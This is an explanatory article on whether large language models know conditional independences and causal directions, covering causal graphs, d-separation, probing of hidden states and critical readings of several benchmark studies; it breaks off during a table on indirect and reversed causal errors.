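# Do large language models know which things are independent and which cause which?

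## What do conditional independence and causal structure mean, and what would it be for a model to know them?

Conditional independence concerns how much learning one fact should change one's expectations about another, and causal structure concerns which things cause which. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large body of text. Nobody gives it a table of which things depend on which, and researchers have asked whether it learns this anyway. Their answers differ, partly because they have tested quite different abilities and called them all knowledge.

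### Conditional independence

Two variables X and Y are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if the same holds for someone who already knows Z. In symbols, with the upright bar standing for "given",

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z)

for every combination of values. Wherever Y and Z can occur together, this amounts to P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z): once one knows Z, learning Y does not change the probability of X.

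Suppose Z is the season, which is summer or winter with equal probability. Let X be high ice-cream sales and Y a drowning. Each has probability 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, and within a season, knowing whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other.

| Season | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X) × P(Y) | P(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Winter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
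| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The last two columns of the bottom row differ. High sales and drownings occur together with probability 0.34, the average of 0.64 and 0.04. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.25. Someone who doesn't know the season and hears that sales are high should raise the probability of a drowning from 0.5 to 0.68, because high sales make it 80% likely that it is summer. Someone who already knows it is summer should leave the probability at 0.8 after hearing the same news.

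The example works only because "season" captures everything that sales and drownings have in common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, conditioning on a common cause will not make its effects independent if the cause is recorded too coarsely. Real summers have hot weeks and cool ones, and in hot weeks more people buy ice cream and more people swim. So whether ice-cream sales and drownings are independent given the season depends on the model of the world one assumes, which makes the question awkward to use as a test.

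### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects and no loops. Each arrow, or direct edge, means that one variable affects another without going through a third variable in the graph. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, and adding an intermediate step can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

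Such a graph lets one break a large probability distribution into small pieces:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = the product, over all i, of P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* gives the short derivation, which orders the variables so that causes come before effects. The rules of probability always let us write the joint distribution as P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) and so on. The causal assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. Each variable's term therefore only needs to condition on that variable's direct causes.

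Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop this approach, gives an example in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality* (2009). The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. If there are four seasons and every other variable is yes-or-no, it takes 63 separate numbers to specify an unrestricted distribution and 17 to specify the factorised one.

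Three variables in a row can connect in three ways, and in two of them the outer variables depend on each other until the middle one is known. One is a chain, X → Z → Y. Rain makes a slippery pavement more likely by wetting it, but if you already know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change how likely it is to be slippery. The other is a fork, X ← Z → Y, where the middle variable is a common cause. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in summer, so they are correlated, but they become independent once you know the season.

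A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, the common effect of two causes. It reverses the pattern, because conditioning on it can make independent causes dependent. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Let X be heads on the first, Y heads on the second, and E at least one head. The coins are independent. Three of the four equally likely outcomes satisfy E, and the first coin shows heads in two of those three, so P(X | E) = 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, the probability that the first did falls back to P(X | E, Y) = 1/2. This is called explaining away, where once we know an effect occurred, learning that one cause was present makes the other less probable. Pearl's example is a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or unusual musical talent. Among its students, grades and talent correlate negatively, even if they are unrelated in the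 general population.

The d-separation rule extends this to graphs of any size. It determines whether a graph implies that X and Y are independent given a set of known variables by checking every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is closed if the middle variable of one of its chains or forks is known, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. If every path is closed, X and Y are independent given the known variables in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in almost all such distributions. The exceptions require an exact balance, such as an indirect effect that fully cancels a direct one. In the garden example, rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, but they become dependent if we also know that the pavement is slippery, because slipperiness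 is downstream of the collider.

### What independence leaves undetermined

The chain and the fork imply the same independences. Graphs that share all their implied independences are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data alone can distinguish them. In the ice-cream example, an implausible chain in which ice-cream sales cause the season and the season causes drownings can fit the data as well as the fork does. If high sales have probability 0.5, summer has probability 0.8 given high sales and 0.2 given low sales, and drownings depend on the season as before, then every joint probability is the same as in the fork.

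Two graphs are equivalent when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. No other graph is equivalent to a lone collider on three variables, so in this case independence determines the direction of the arrows, but only if there is no unobserved common cause.

An intervention can distinguish the fork from the chain. Suppose the city gives ice cream away, forcing consumption up in every season. The probability of a drowning then rises to 0.68 in the chain but stays at 0.5 in the fork. Pearl writes the probability of Y when X is forced as P(Y | do(X)), to distinguish it from P(Y | X), the probability when X is only observed. Without an experiment, one needs assumptions to tell such graphs apart. Knowing the time order is often enough, since later events do not cause earlier ones. Some assumptions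 about the form of the effects are also enough. For example, if the variables are continuous, the effects linear, and the noise independent and not bell-shaped, the distribution determines the whole graph. For discrete variables with no restriction on the form of the effects, the distribution determines only the graph's equivalence class.

A language model could therefore be right about every independence in some domain and still have the direction of half the causal arrows wrong. But it is trained on text, which, unlike a table of observations, can include causal claims and reports of experiments. These can give the direction of an arrow that no correlation in the underlying data would reveal.

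### Looking inside a model

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A final linear map turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, fits one logistic regression per layer on 80% of the labelled hidden states and scores it on the remaining 20%. A high score means that some weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state separates the cases, but a low score may mean only that the information is present in a form no weighted sum can pick up.

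High scores also need careful interpretation, because the probe is itself trained on labels and may memorise which words go with which label. A common check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to train the same probe on random labels for each word and see how much worse it does. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) attributes the problem to the three ways a property can raise the probe's accuracy: through the text used to train the language model, the examples used to train the probe, and the examples used to score it. Only the first is relevant to what the model has learned.

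An intervention on a hidden state changes it during a run to see whether the model's output changes. Researchers may erase one direction from the vector, push the vector along a direction, or copy in the whole hidden state from a different prompt. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the direction to erase or push along often comes from a probe. The same weighted sum can therefore be used first to measure a hidden state and then to change it.

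### Three senses of "the model knows"

Saying that a model knows ice-cream sales and drownings are independent given the season may mean that it answers correctly when asked whether they are, that we can read this information from its hidden states, or that it uses the information when it computes its output.

Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to get for the wrong reason. Ice cream and drownings are a stock example in statistics teaching, so a model may repeat the textbook answer without representing anything about common causes. On a yes-or-no question, guessing succeeds half the time. Ding and Zhang (2026) warn in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that a correct score on a causal benchmark need not mean that the model has understood the question. Whenever the model outputs "yes", that word can be read from the last hidden state, since the output is a linear function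 of that state. The correct answer doesn't show whether the hidden states also hold something more general, which would change if the question replaced the season, a common cause, with a common effect.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes recovered the depth of nesting from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one connection through which a closing bracket draws on its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014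 for a randomly chosen connection. The networks had only two layers, and other interventions in the paper suggest that depth plays some part in setting up that connection, so it would overstate the result to say that the networks did not use depth. Still, the probe's score did not show how much their behaviour depended on it.

Hidden states can also influence a model's output when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the middle layers, the hidden states of image patches that contained objects influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the hidden states of such patches, but these states no longer influenced the output. So a probe's failure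 to find information is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Information that a probe can read from a model's hidden states may also have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose a hidden state held only two numbers. The output layer uses only the first to choose between "yes" and "no", and the second tracks whether the two variables in the question are independent. A probe would find the right answer in the second number, but the model's reply would not depend on it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports something similar in the open language model Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states distinguish singular from plural subjects earlier in training than its output does. In a task with about 50 candidate answers, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. Ding and Zhang find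 a comparable gap between probe and model on questions about cause and effect.

Finally, using a piece of information to make predictions does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about it correctly. A model might use the season to predict the next word of a story set on a beach, yet fail when a prompt asks directly whether two variables are independent given the season. Answering that question requires judging how two probabilities relate, which is not necessary for predicting the story's next word.

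### Two meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe relations in the world that a model may represent, such as the relation between smoking and lung cancer. It can also describe experiments on the model itself, in which researchers alter a hidden state or a connection and observe the effect on the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the experimental sense when it contrasts the availability of information with its "causal use", and that information could be about anything. The information about brackets in Sharma and colleagues' work, for example, has causal use in the network but does not concern causal relations in the world.

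Ding and Zhang use both senses. They ask whether hidden states encode which of two things causes the other, then erase a direction from those states to test whether the model relies on it. Jin and Rinard also use both, drawing one causal graph of how a text came about and extending it to cover the training of the model and the probe. The term "causal language model" uses the word in a third, unrelated sense, for a model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. Because these senses are separate, a paper that reports "causal evidence" about a language model may not have tested the model's knowledge of causes, and finding a representation of cause and effect with a probe doesn't require a causal experiment.

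## How well do language models judge whether two things are independent given a third?

Researchers test this in two ways. They ask a model whether X is independent of Y given Z (an independence question) and check the answer against a causal graph, or they ask how probable X is under various conditions and check whether the probabilities relate to each other as the graph implies. The two tests can disagree, because a model may answer an independence question about a familiar example correctly but be unable to give consistent probabilities for it.

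### Independence questions

Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery*, put independence questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, to find out whether a language model could stand in for the human experts who help draw causal graphs when data are scarce. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in the relevant field, described the setting and each variable briefly, and asked whether one variable was conditionally independent of another given some of the rest. The model had to explain its reasoning, then answer YES or NO and state its uncertainty as a percentage. They also told it to rely on available knowledge rather than data, and to answer even when unsure.

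A model's answers vary from run to run, so Cohrs and colleagues collected ten for each question and combined them, either by majority vote or with a statistical test. The test keeps a default answer unless the votes against it are too lopsided to attribute to chance at the 5% level. If the default is "dependent", the pair counts as independent only when YES clearly outnumbers NO, and if the default is "independent", it counts as dependent only when NO clearly outnumbers YES. The test also rejects the default more easily than the 5% level implies. For a split of 16 votes to 4, Cohrs and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0001, but a fair coin tossed 20 times gives 16 or more heads with probability 0.006. Even when all ten answers agree, they come from one model rather than ten experts, and that model may be consistently wrong.

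The questions came from seven problems:

- a textbook network in which smoking and pollution cause lung cancer, which in turn causes positive X-rays and shortness of breath
- another textbook network, in which a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and either of two neighbours may phone when it rings
- "asia", an eight-variable textbook network about chest disease
- the Sachs graph, which links 11 proteins and lipids that carry signals inside cells
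- a hypothesised pathway from Arctic sea ice in autumn to the polar vortex in winter
- a hypothesis that the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure, is the only common cause of summer rain in Denmark and around the Mediterranean
- 15 pairs of statistics that happen to correlate, such as the number of films Nicolas Cage appears in each year and the number of people who drown in pools

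For most of these, the models had to judge whether each pair of variables was independent given each possible set of the others. For the Sachs graph, Cohrs and colleagues asked about independence given at most one other variable, and for the correlated pairs they asked only about independence with no other variables given.

The first test was whether the answer changed when X and Y swapped places, which it never should. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in both orders for only 51% of the questions, and GPT-4 for 87%. But GPT-4 also answered NO more than 70% of the time, which makes agreement more likely by chance. Two unrelated sets of answers that are each 70% NO would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a model that always answered NO would agree with itself every time.

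### What a constant answer would score

The same worry applies to accuracy. The lung-cancer graph has five variables and so ten pairs, and each pair has eight possible sets of known variables, from none to all three of the others. Of these 80 statements, 59 are dependences and 21 are independences according to d-separation. A model that always answers "dependent" would therefore score 0.74, both here and on the burglary graph, which has the same shape. In the asia graph, 1,121 of 1,792 statements are dependences, or 0.63. The published scores imply a share of about 0.94 for the Sachs graph and 0.75 for the sea-ice graph. The Sachs share is high because the graph is dense, and knowing a single variable seldom closes every path between two others.

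The table lists these baselines beside the accuracies that Cohrs and colleagues report. Each range covers simple voting and both versions of the statistical test.

| Problem | Always "dependent" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of true independences GPT-4 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.74 | 0.47–0.72 | 0.70–0.73 | 12–26% |
| Burglary | 0.74 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.79–0.88 | 100% |
| Asia | 0.63 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.73–0.76 | 48–72% |
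| Sachs | about 0.94 | 0.20–0.81 | 0.93–0.94 | 10% at most |
| Sea ice | about 0.75 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.74–0.75 | apparently none |

The last column depends on a correction to the published table, which appears to have swapped the headings for precision (the share of a model's "independent" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true independences that it finds). For GPT-4 with simple voting on lung cancer, the table lists precision 0.17, recall 0.54 and accuracy 0.72. A model with that recall would find about 11 of the 21 independences, and with that precision it would have to call about 67 of the 80 statements independent. Its accuracy would then be about 0.19. Swapping the headings gives an accuracy of 0.74, and the small remaining gap probably reflects tied votes. The other rows also fit once the headings are swapped.

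GPT-3.5 scores below the constant answer on all five problems, however its votes are combined, and GPT-4 does no better than the constant answer on three. The published table leaves precision, recall and their combined score, F1, blank for sea ice and for simple voting on the Sachs graph because they could not be computed, as happens when a model never answers "independent". Cohrs and colleagues note that GPT-4 has the highest accuracy of any method on the Sachs graph, but this is therefore almost no evidence of what it knows about proteins.

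Accuracy can also understate how well a method finds independences. On the Sachs graph, the data-driven method has an accuracy of only 0.61, far below that of always giving the same answer, yet it found 85% of the independences. It also raised many false alarms, since only 12% of its "independent" answers were right.

GPT-4 clearly beats the constant answer on burglary and asia. The description of the burglary problem contained nearly everything about how the variables connect, so GPT-4 mostly had to work out what followed from it. The asia result is better evidence of knowledge. In its best version, GPT-4 found 72% of the independences, and 66% of its "independent" verdicts were right. Asia is a standard teaching example, so its graph may have been in GPT-4's training text. However, the lung-cancer network is also a standard example, and GPT-4 did badly on it.

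A single accuracy figure also hides how a model does on the most interesting cases. In the burglary graph, burglary and earthquake are independent but become dependent once one learns about the alarm or a phone call. This change, known as explaining away, affects only 7 of the 80 statements, so a model that missed it entirely but got everything else right would still score 0.91.

The 15 correlated pairs produced the opposite pattern. GPT-4's majority answer was "independent" for 13 of them, often by 20 votes to none. One exception was American chicken consumption and crude oil imports, where its explanation was that oil prices affect the cost of feed and transport, and that the wider economy affects both. Together with the Sachs and sea-ice results, this suggests that in many of its answers GPT-4 called things dependent if they belonged to the same subject and independent if they didn't,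 with little regard for what was already known. Its answers on burglary and asia show that it did not always do this. A test to rule this explanation out would keep X and Y fixed and change only Z, for example from a common cause to a common effect, with as many independent cases as dependent ones.

Some of the GPT-4 answers scored as errors may be correct about the real world. The textbook graphs leave out weak links to stay simple. In the lung-cancer network, smoking leads to shortness of breath only through cancer, but real smoking can cause it in other ways too. Anyone who knows this should say that smoking and shortness of breath remain dependent given cancer, but that answer would be wrong according to the answer key. The correlated pairs have the reverse problem. Their compiler picked them because they correlate in the data, so a statistical test on those data would find every pair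 dependent.

### From answers to a graph

Cohrs and colleagues also fed the answers to the PC algorithm, a standard method for building a causal graph from independences. The algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, has three steps, which the lung-cancer example illustrates.

1. PC starts by linking every pair of variables, then looks for independences and deletes the link between any two variables that are independent given some set of others. Smoking and pollution are independent with nothing known, so their link goes. Smoking and the X-ray result are independent given cancer, so that link goes too. Of the ten original links, the four that join cancer to each other variable survive.
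2. It then finds the colliders. Wherever two unlinked variables are both linked to a third, PC checks whether the third was in the set that made them independent. If it wasn't, it must be a collider. Smoking and pollution were independent without cancer being known, so both arrows point into cancer.
3. Finally, PC directs any remaining link for which one direction would create a new collider or a loop. An arrow from the X-ray result into cancer would make a collider with smoking, which step 2 has already excluded, so the arrow runs from cancer to the X-ray. The same argument applies to shortness of breath.

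Here the independences determine every arrow. In general, PC with perfect answers recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence. It also assumes that no common cause is missing from the list of variables, and that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, a condition called faithfulness.

PC can permanently delete a real link if the model wrongly answers "independent", whereas a wrong "dependent" leaves a link in place that a later question about the same pair may still remove. A model that leans towards "dependent", as GPT-4 did, will therefore tend to produce graphs with too many links.

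On lung cancer, PC kept all four correct links but added two, from smoking and from pollution to shortness of breath. It gave none of the links a direction. Correct answers about smoking and pollution would have been enough to direct some of them, even with the extra links, so the model must have made mistakes about that pair too. On burglary, PC recovered the right set of links despite some wrong answers, because wrong answers about two variables with no direct link are often harmless as long as PC finds at least one set that separates them. On asia, PC came close to the right links, but it left the visit to Asia unconnected and linked the X-ray result only to bronchitis, when in the true graph the result depends on tuberculosis and lung cancer.

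Danish and Mediterranean rain should be independent given the North Atlantic Oscillation, but the model voted 17 to 3 that they are dependent. The vote for dependence was 20 to 0 on every other question about these variables, so the three votes for independence were a weak sign of the right structure, which majority voting discarded. Requiring a unanimous vote for dependence would have produced the expected graph. But nobody would know to choose that rule without knowing the graph, and Cohrs and colleagues think the expected graph is itself debatable.

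PC also treats every answer as correct, even when answers conflict. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a case in which statistical tests indicated that two variables were independent, and also that they were independent given their common effect. Both can hold only if the two variables are cut off from the rest of the graph, which many of the other tests contradicted. PC-style methods give both results equal weight, but the paper's method discards the least credible results until the rest are consistent, which in this case led to the true graph. A language model's answers could be filtered in the same way, though the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cohrs and colleagues advise against running PC on a language model alone unless the graph is small.

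GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable set of independence questions for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) has reasoning models carry out the steps of PC, but it gives them the independences in the prompt. The closest evidence on newer models comes from asking them for probabilities.

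### Asking for probabilities

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann designed for people. Each prompt describes a world with two causes and a common effect, which makes the effect a collider. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The prompt then reports an observation, such as low mobility and low urbanisation, and asks how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that interest in religion is low. There are 11 such questions, each with a version in sociology, economics and meteorology. The researchers compared four models with 48 undergraduates who had answered the same questions.

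The prompt doesn't say how common the causes are or how strongly they act, so no single number is correct. But the graph still restricts how the numbers relate. Write C₁ and C₂ for the causes and E for the effect. As long as nothing is known about E, learning about one cause should leave the other alone:

P(C₁ | C₂ present) = P(C₁ | C₂ absent).

Once E is known to be present, explaining away should make this difference positive:

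P(C₁ | E, C₂ absent) − P(C₁ | E, C₂ present).

How large it should be depends on what one believes about the effect. A common assumption is that each cause, when present, produces the effect with probability m, that unmentioned causes produce it with probability b, and that these processes don't interfere with each other. The effect then fails to occur with probability (1 − b)(1 − m) if one cause is present and (1 − b)(1 − m)² if both are. If each cause is present half the time, Bayes' rule gives these figures:

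| Strength m | Unmentioned causes b | P(C₁ \| E, C₂ absent) | P(C₁ \| E, C₂ present) | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

People typically show explaining away of about 0.1. The bottom row shows that this is about the right amount for someone who thinks the stated causes are weak and other causes are common, so it isn't necessarily a bias, as psychologists usually describe it. But no choice of m and b can make the two causes dependent before the effect is known, so a violation of independence is a clearer sign that a person or a model isn't reasoning according to the graph. People do violate independence, tending to think that one cause is more likely when the other is present, as if good things, or bad ones, came together.

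Of the four models, GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and both did so more than people. GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro instead judged one cause more likely after learning that the other was present, even when the effect was known. These two also violated the independence of the causes more than people did. Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating the causes as independent. GPT-4o erred slightly in the opposite direction from people, treating one cause as evidence against the other before anything was known about the effect. GPT-4o may have learned explaining away and applied it too widely.

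A model could reasonably connect urbanisation with low religiosity if urban societies really are less religious. To guard against this, the experiment reverses the direction of the variables in different versions, so that some prompts say that high urbanisation causes low mobility. A real-world association should then help in some versions and hurt in others. The models' answers varied somewhat more between subjects than people's did, which Dettki and colleagues take as a sign that the models relied more on what they knew about each subject.

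### Newer models on the same task

Later models do much better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short workshop paper, reports that 27 of 30 models explained away. The 30 appear to include the same model at different settings, such as GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Eight of them violated the independence of the causes when they had to answer immediately. Asking them to reason step by step first helped most of these but made a few worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed no violation.

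Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, then tested whether changing the prompts would disrupt this behaviour in more than 20 models. They replaced names such as "urbanisation" with random characters in some prompts, and inserted irrelevant text in others, either filler Latin or sentences from another cover story. Most models still kept the causes independent and explained away more than people did. Irrelevant text made violations more frequent, though they were still smaller than those people made, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored the amount of explaining away. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically in all eight combinations of conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was consistent only when it reasoned first.

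No model can have read anything about how "u8jzPde0Ig" relates to "xLd6GncfBA", so its answers must come from the structure in the prompt. The answers therefore can't show that the model knows which things in the world are independent. They also don't show that it could work out independences in a larger graph, since the collider is the only structure the task uses.

The wording may also help. The prompts in the 2026 tests state that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect. Strictly, this means that each cause can act without the other, but the two could still tend to occur together. A model could give the expected answer by relying on the word "independently" without considering the graph. This could account for the flat response before the effect is known. It would not account for explaining away, which requires the model to treat the causes as dependent despite the wording.

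Dettki and colleagues also fitted the formula with m and b to each model's answers. For most models, the fitted strengths were higher than for people, and unmentioned causes played a smaller role. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the top row of the table above, in which the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. Ignoring unmentioned causes is sensible in a puzzle but not in a medical history, where the patient may have a disease that nobody has mentioned. The prompts don't specify whether to consider such causes, so people and models may differ partly because they interpreted the question differently. People who suspected that an unmentioned factor influenced both causes would have been right to treat those causes as dependent.

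### Do the probabilities match the world?

These collider tasks include the graph in the question. Comparing a model's probabilities with data can test whether it knows the dependences among real things. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, May 2025) does this with ten large American datasets on subjects such as health, work, education and crime. One question was whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the proportions in a national survey. If the letter for "yes" had probability 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, they took the model's estimate to be 25%.

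Their scoring gives a model 0 if its estimates are no closer to the data than an even spread over the possible answers. On the harder yes-or-no questions, which describe a person by two to five characteristics, a model must also beat a baseline that always gives the more common answer to score above 0. It gets 100 if its estimates are statistically indistinguishable from the data. Scores in between are roughly the percentage of the baseline's error that the model removes. The best average score was 28 for questions with one characteristic and 17 for the harder ones. Models did best on subjects where the exact figures are available online, such as the sex of people in each occupation, so they may have memorised some of these figures.

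The result mostly concerns open models of up to 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and it depends on how one interprets their answers. When asked whether "a person aged 16" has used marijuana, a model may put nearly all its probability on the more likely answer, and so score badly even if it has learned the true rate. In an appendix, Plečko and colleagues compare this method with asking the model for the rate directly.

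A low score is also weak evidence that a model misjudges independence. In the ice-cream example, a drowning has probability 0.8 in summer whether or not ice-cream sales are high. A model that estimated 0.6 in both cases would have the wrong rate but would correctly treat drownings and sales as independent given the season. Estimates of 0.85 with high sales and 0.75 with low sales would be much closer to the true rate, but would wrongly make drownings depend on sales. No test of this kind seems to have scored models on whether their estimates reflect the independence, although the same survey data could supply the correct answers.

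### Do the probabilities fit together?

Checking whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other requires no data. The law of total probability requires an event's overall probability to equal the average of its probabilities in each group, weighted by group size. In the ice-cream example, the overall probability of 0.5 for drownings is such an average.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested this on current frontier models. They repeatedly split a population in two and asked the model for an estimate about each subgroup. They then averaged these estimates back up and compared the result with the model's direct estimate for the whole population. The two often disagreed. When the prompt asked the model to answer as a member of the group, the average over small groups was often closer to human survey data than the direct estimate was.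 They call this the "macro fallacy" and conclude that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups that they don't reliably use when estimating for the whole population.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that when several components of one system supply probabilities, each component's numbers can be coherent on their own while the combined set violates the basic rules of probability. Asking a model each question in a fresh prompt carries a similar risk, because the model gives each answer without seeing the others.

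When a model breaks the law of total probability, whether it seems to treat two things as independent can depend on which questions the researcher asks. Suppose a model puts the probability of a drowning in summer at 0.8 if ice-cream sales are high, 0.8 if they are low, and 0.7 if the prompt doesn't mention sales. Comparing high sales with low sales suggests that the model treats drownings and sales as independent given the season, but comparing high sales with no information about sales suggests that it doesn't. For a person with consistent beliefs, the two comparisons always agree, because the third probability has to be a weighted average of the other two.

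## How well do language models say which things cause which?

Even perfect answers to independence questions would not determine the direction of many causal arrows. A language model might still have learned those directions, because people write down what causes what. The simplest test is to name two things and ask the model whether one causes the other.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT models the names of variables, with no measurements, and asked about causes. Their paper, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, is the usual reference for this approach. One of their tests used 100 true and false causal relations about neuropathic pain, according to the survey *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024). *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) reports that in 2023, methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the best existing algorithms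 at discovering causal graphs.

This was surprising because X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so data on two variables alone cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions. But the comparison was uneven because the algorithms were given only unlabelled data, while the language models were given the variables' names instead. Anyone who knows that altitude affects temperature, and not the reverse, would also do better than an algorithm given two unlabelled columns of numbers.

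Deciding which of two related things causes the other is also easier than drawing a causal graph, where most pairs have no arrow between them. *ACCESS* (2025) mixed 1,494 causal pairs of everyday events with 1,000 random pairs, and the best of the four models it tested, GPT-4o-mini, reached only modest accuracy.

### Asking about every arrow in a graph

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs. The models answered about 2.5 million questions in total. All the models have openly available weights and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Seven have 4 to 14 billion parameters and five have 31 to 72 billion. Several date from 2024, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

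Each question came in five forms. The simplest gave only the names of the variables and a description of the subject. The second added definitions. The other three included the definitions plus a request for step-by-step reasoning, five worked examples, or both.

The table gives averages for the five larger models. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that match an arrow in the reference graph, and recall is the share of arrows that the models found.

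| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Share of ordered pairs with an arrow | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (chest disease) | 7 | 8 | 19% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 12% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 26 | 6.8% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 39 | 2.6% | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
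| Munin1 (nerve and muscle tests) | 186 | 273 | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Answering "yes" at random would give the precision in the fourth column, and the larger models do better than that on every graph. But they also answer "yes" far too often. The distance between two graphs is the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. By this measure, a graph with no arrows is closer to the reference than the average graph built from the larger models' answers in every case except AsiaM, and closer than the average graph built from the smaller models' answers in every case.

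How often a model answers "yes" depends heavily on the prompt. On the Munin1 network, Llama 3.3 70B found 0.4% of the arrows when it was given definitions and answered immediately, and 83.5% when it reasoned first. Its precision was about 1% both times. Reasoning made it more likely to answer "yes" but hardly better at telling arrows from non-arrows.

### Indirect and reversed causes

Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs with no arrow from A to B in the reference graph into three groups. The models wrongly reported that A directly causes B 40.0% of the time when the graph had a longer path from A to B, 36.0% of the time when the arrow ran from B to A, and 28.2% of the time for the remaining pairs. These pooled rates mostly reflect Munin1, which supplies 83% of the pairs. But the models made this error more often for indirect causes than for the remaining pairs on all six graphs, and more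 often for reversed pairs than for the remaining pairs on five.

The last group includes unrelated pairs, pairs with a common cause, and pairs in which B affects A through a longer path, so the rate for unrelated pairs alone may be lower than 28.2%. The group is so large that it accounts for about nine in ten of the false arrows.

Indirect and reversed errors damage a graph in different ways. In an example from the paper, exposure to a virus (A) causes infection (B), which causes a positive test (C). The only independence this chain implies is between A and C given B.

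| Graph the model draws | A and C, nothing known | A and C, given B | Does forcing A change C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: A → B → C | dependent | independent | yes |
| Indirect error: A → C added | dependent | dependent | yes |
| B → C reversed: A → B ← C | independent | dependent | no |
| A → B reversed: A ← B → C | dependent | independent | no |

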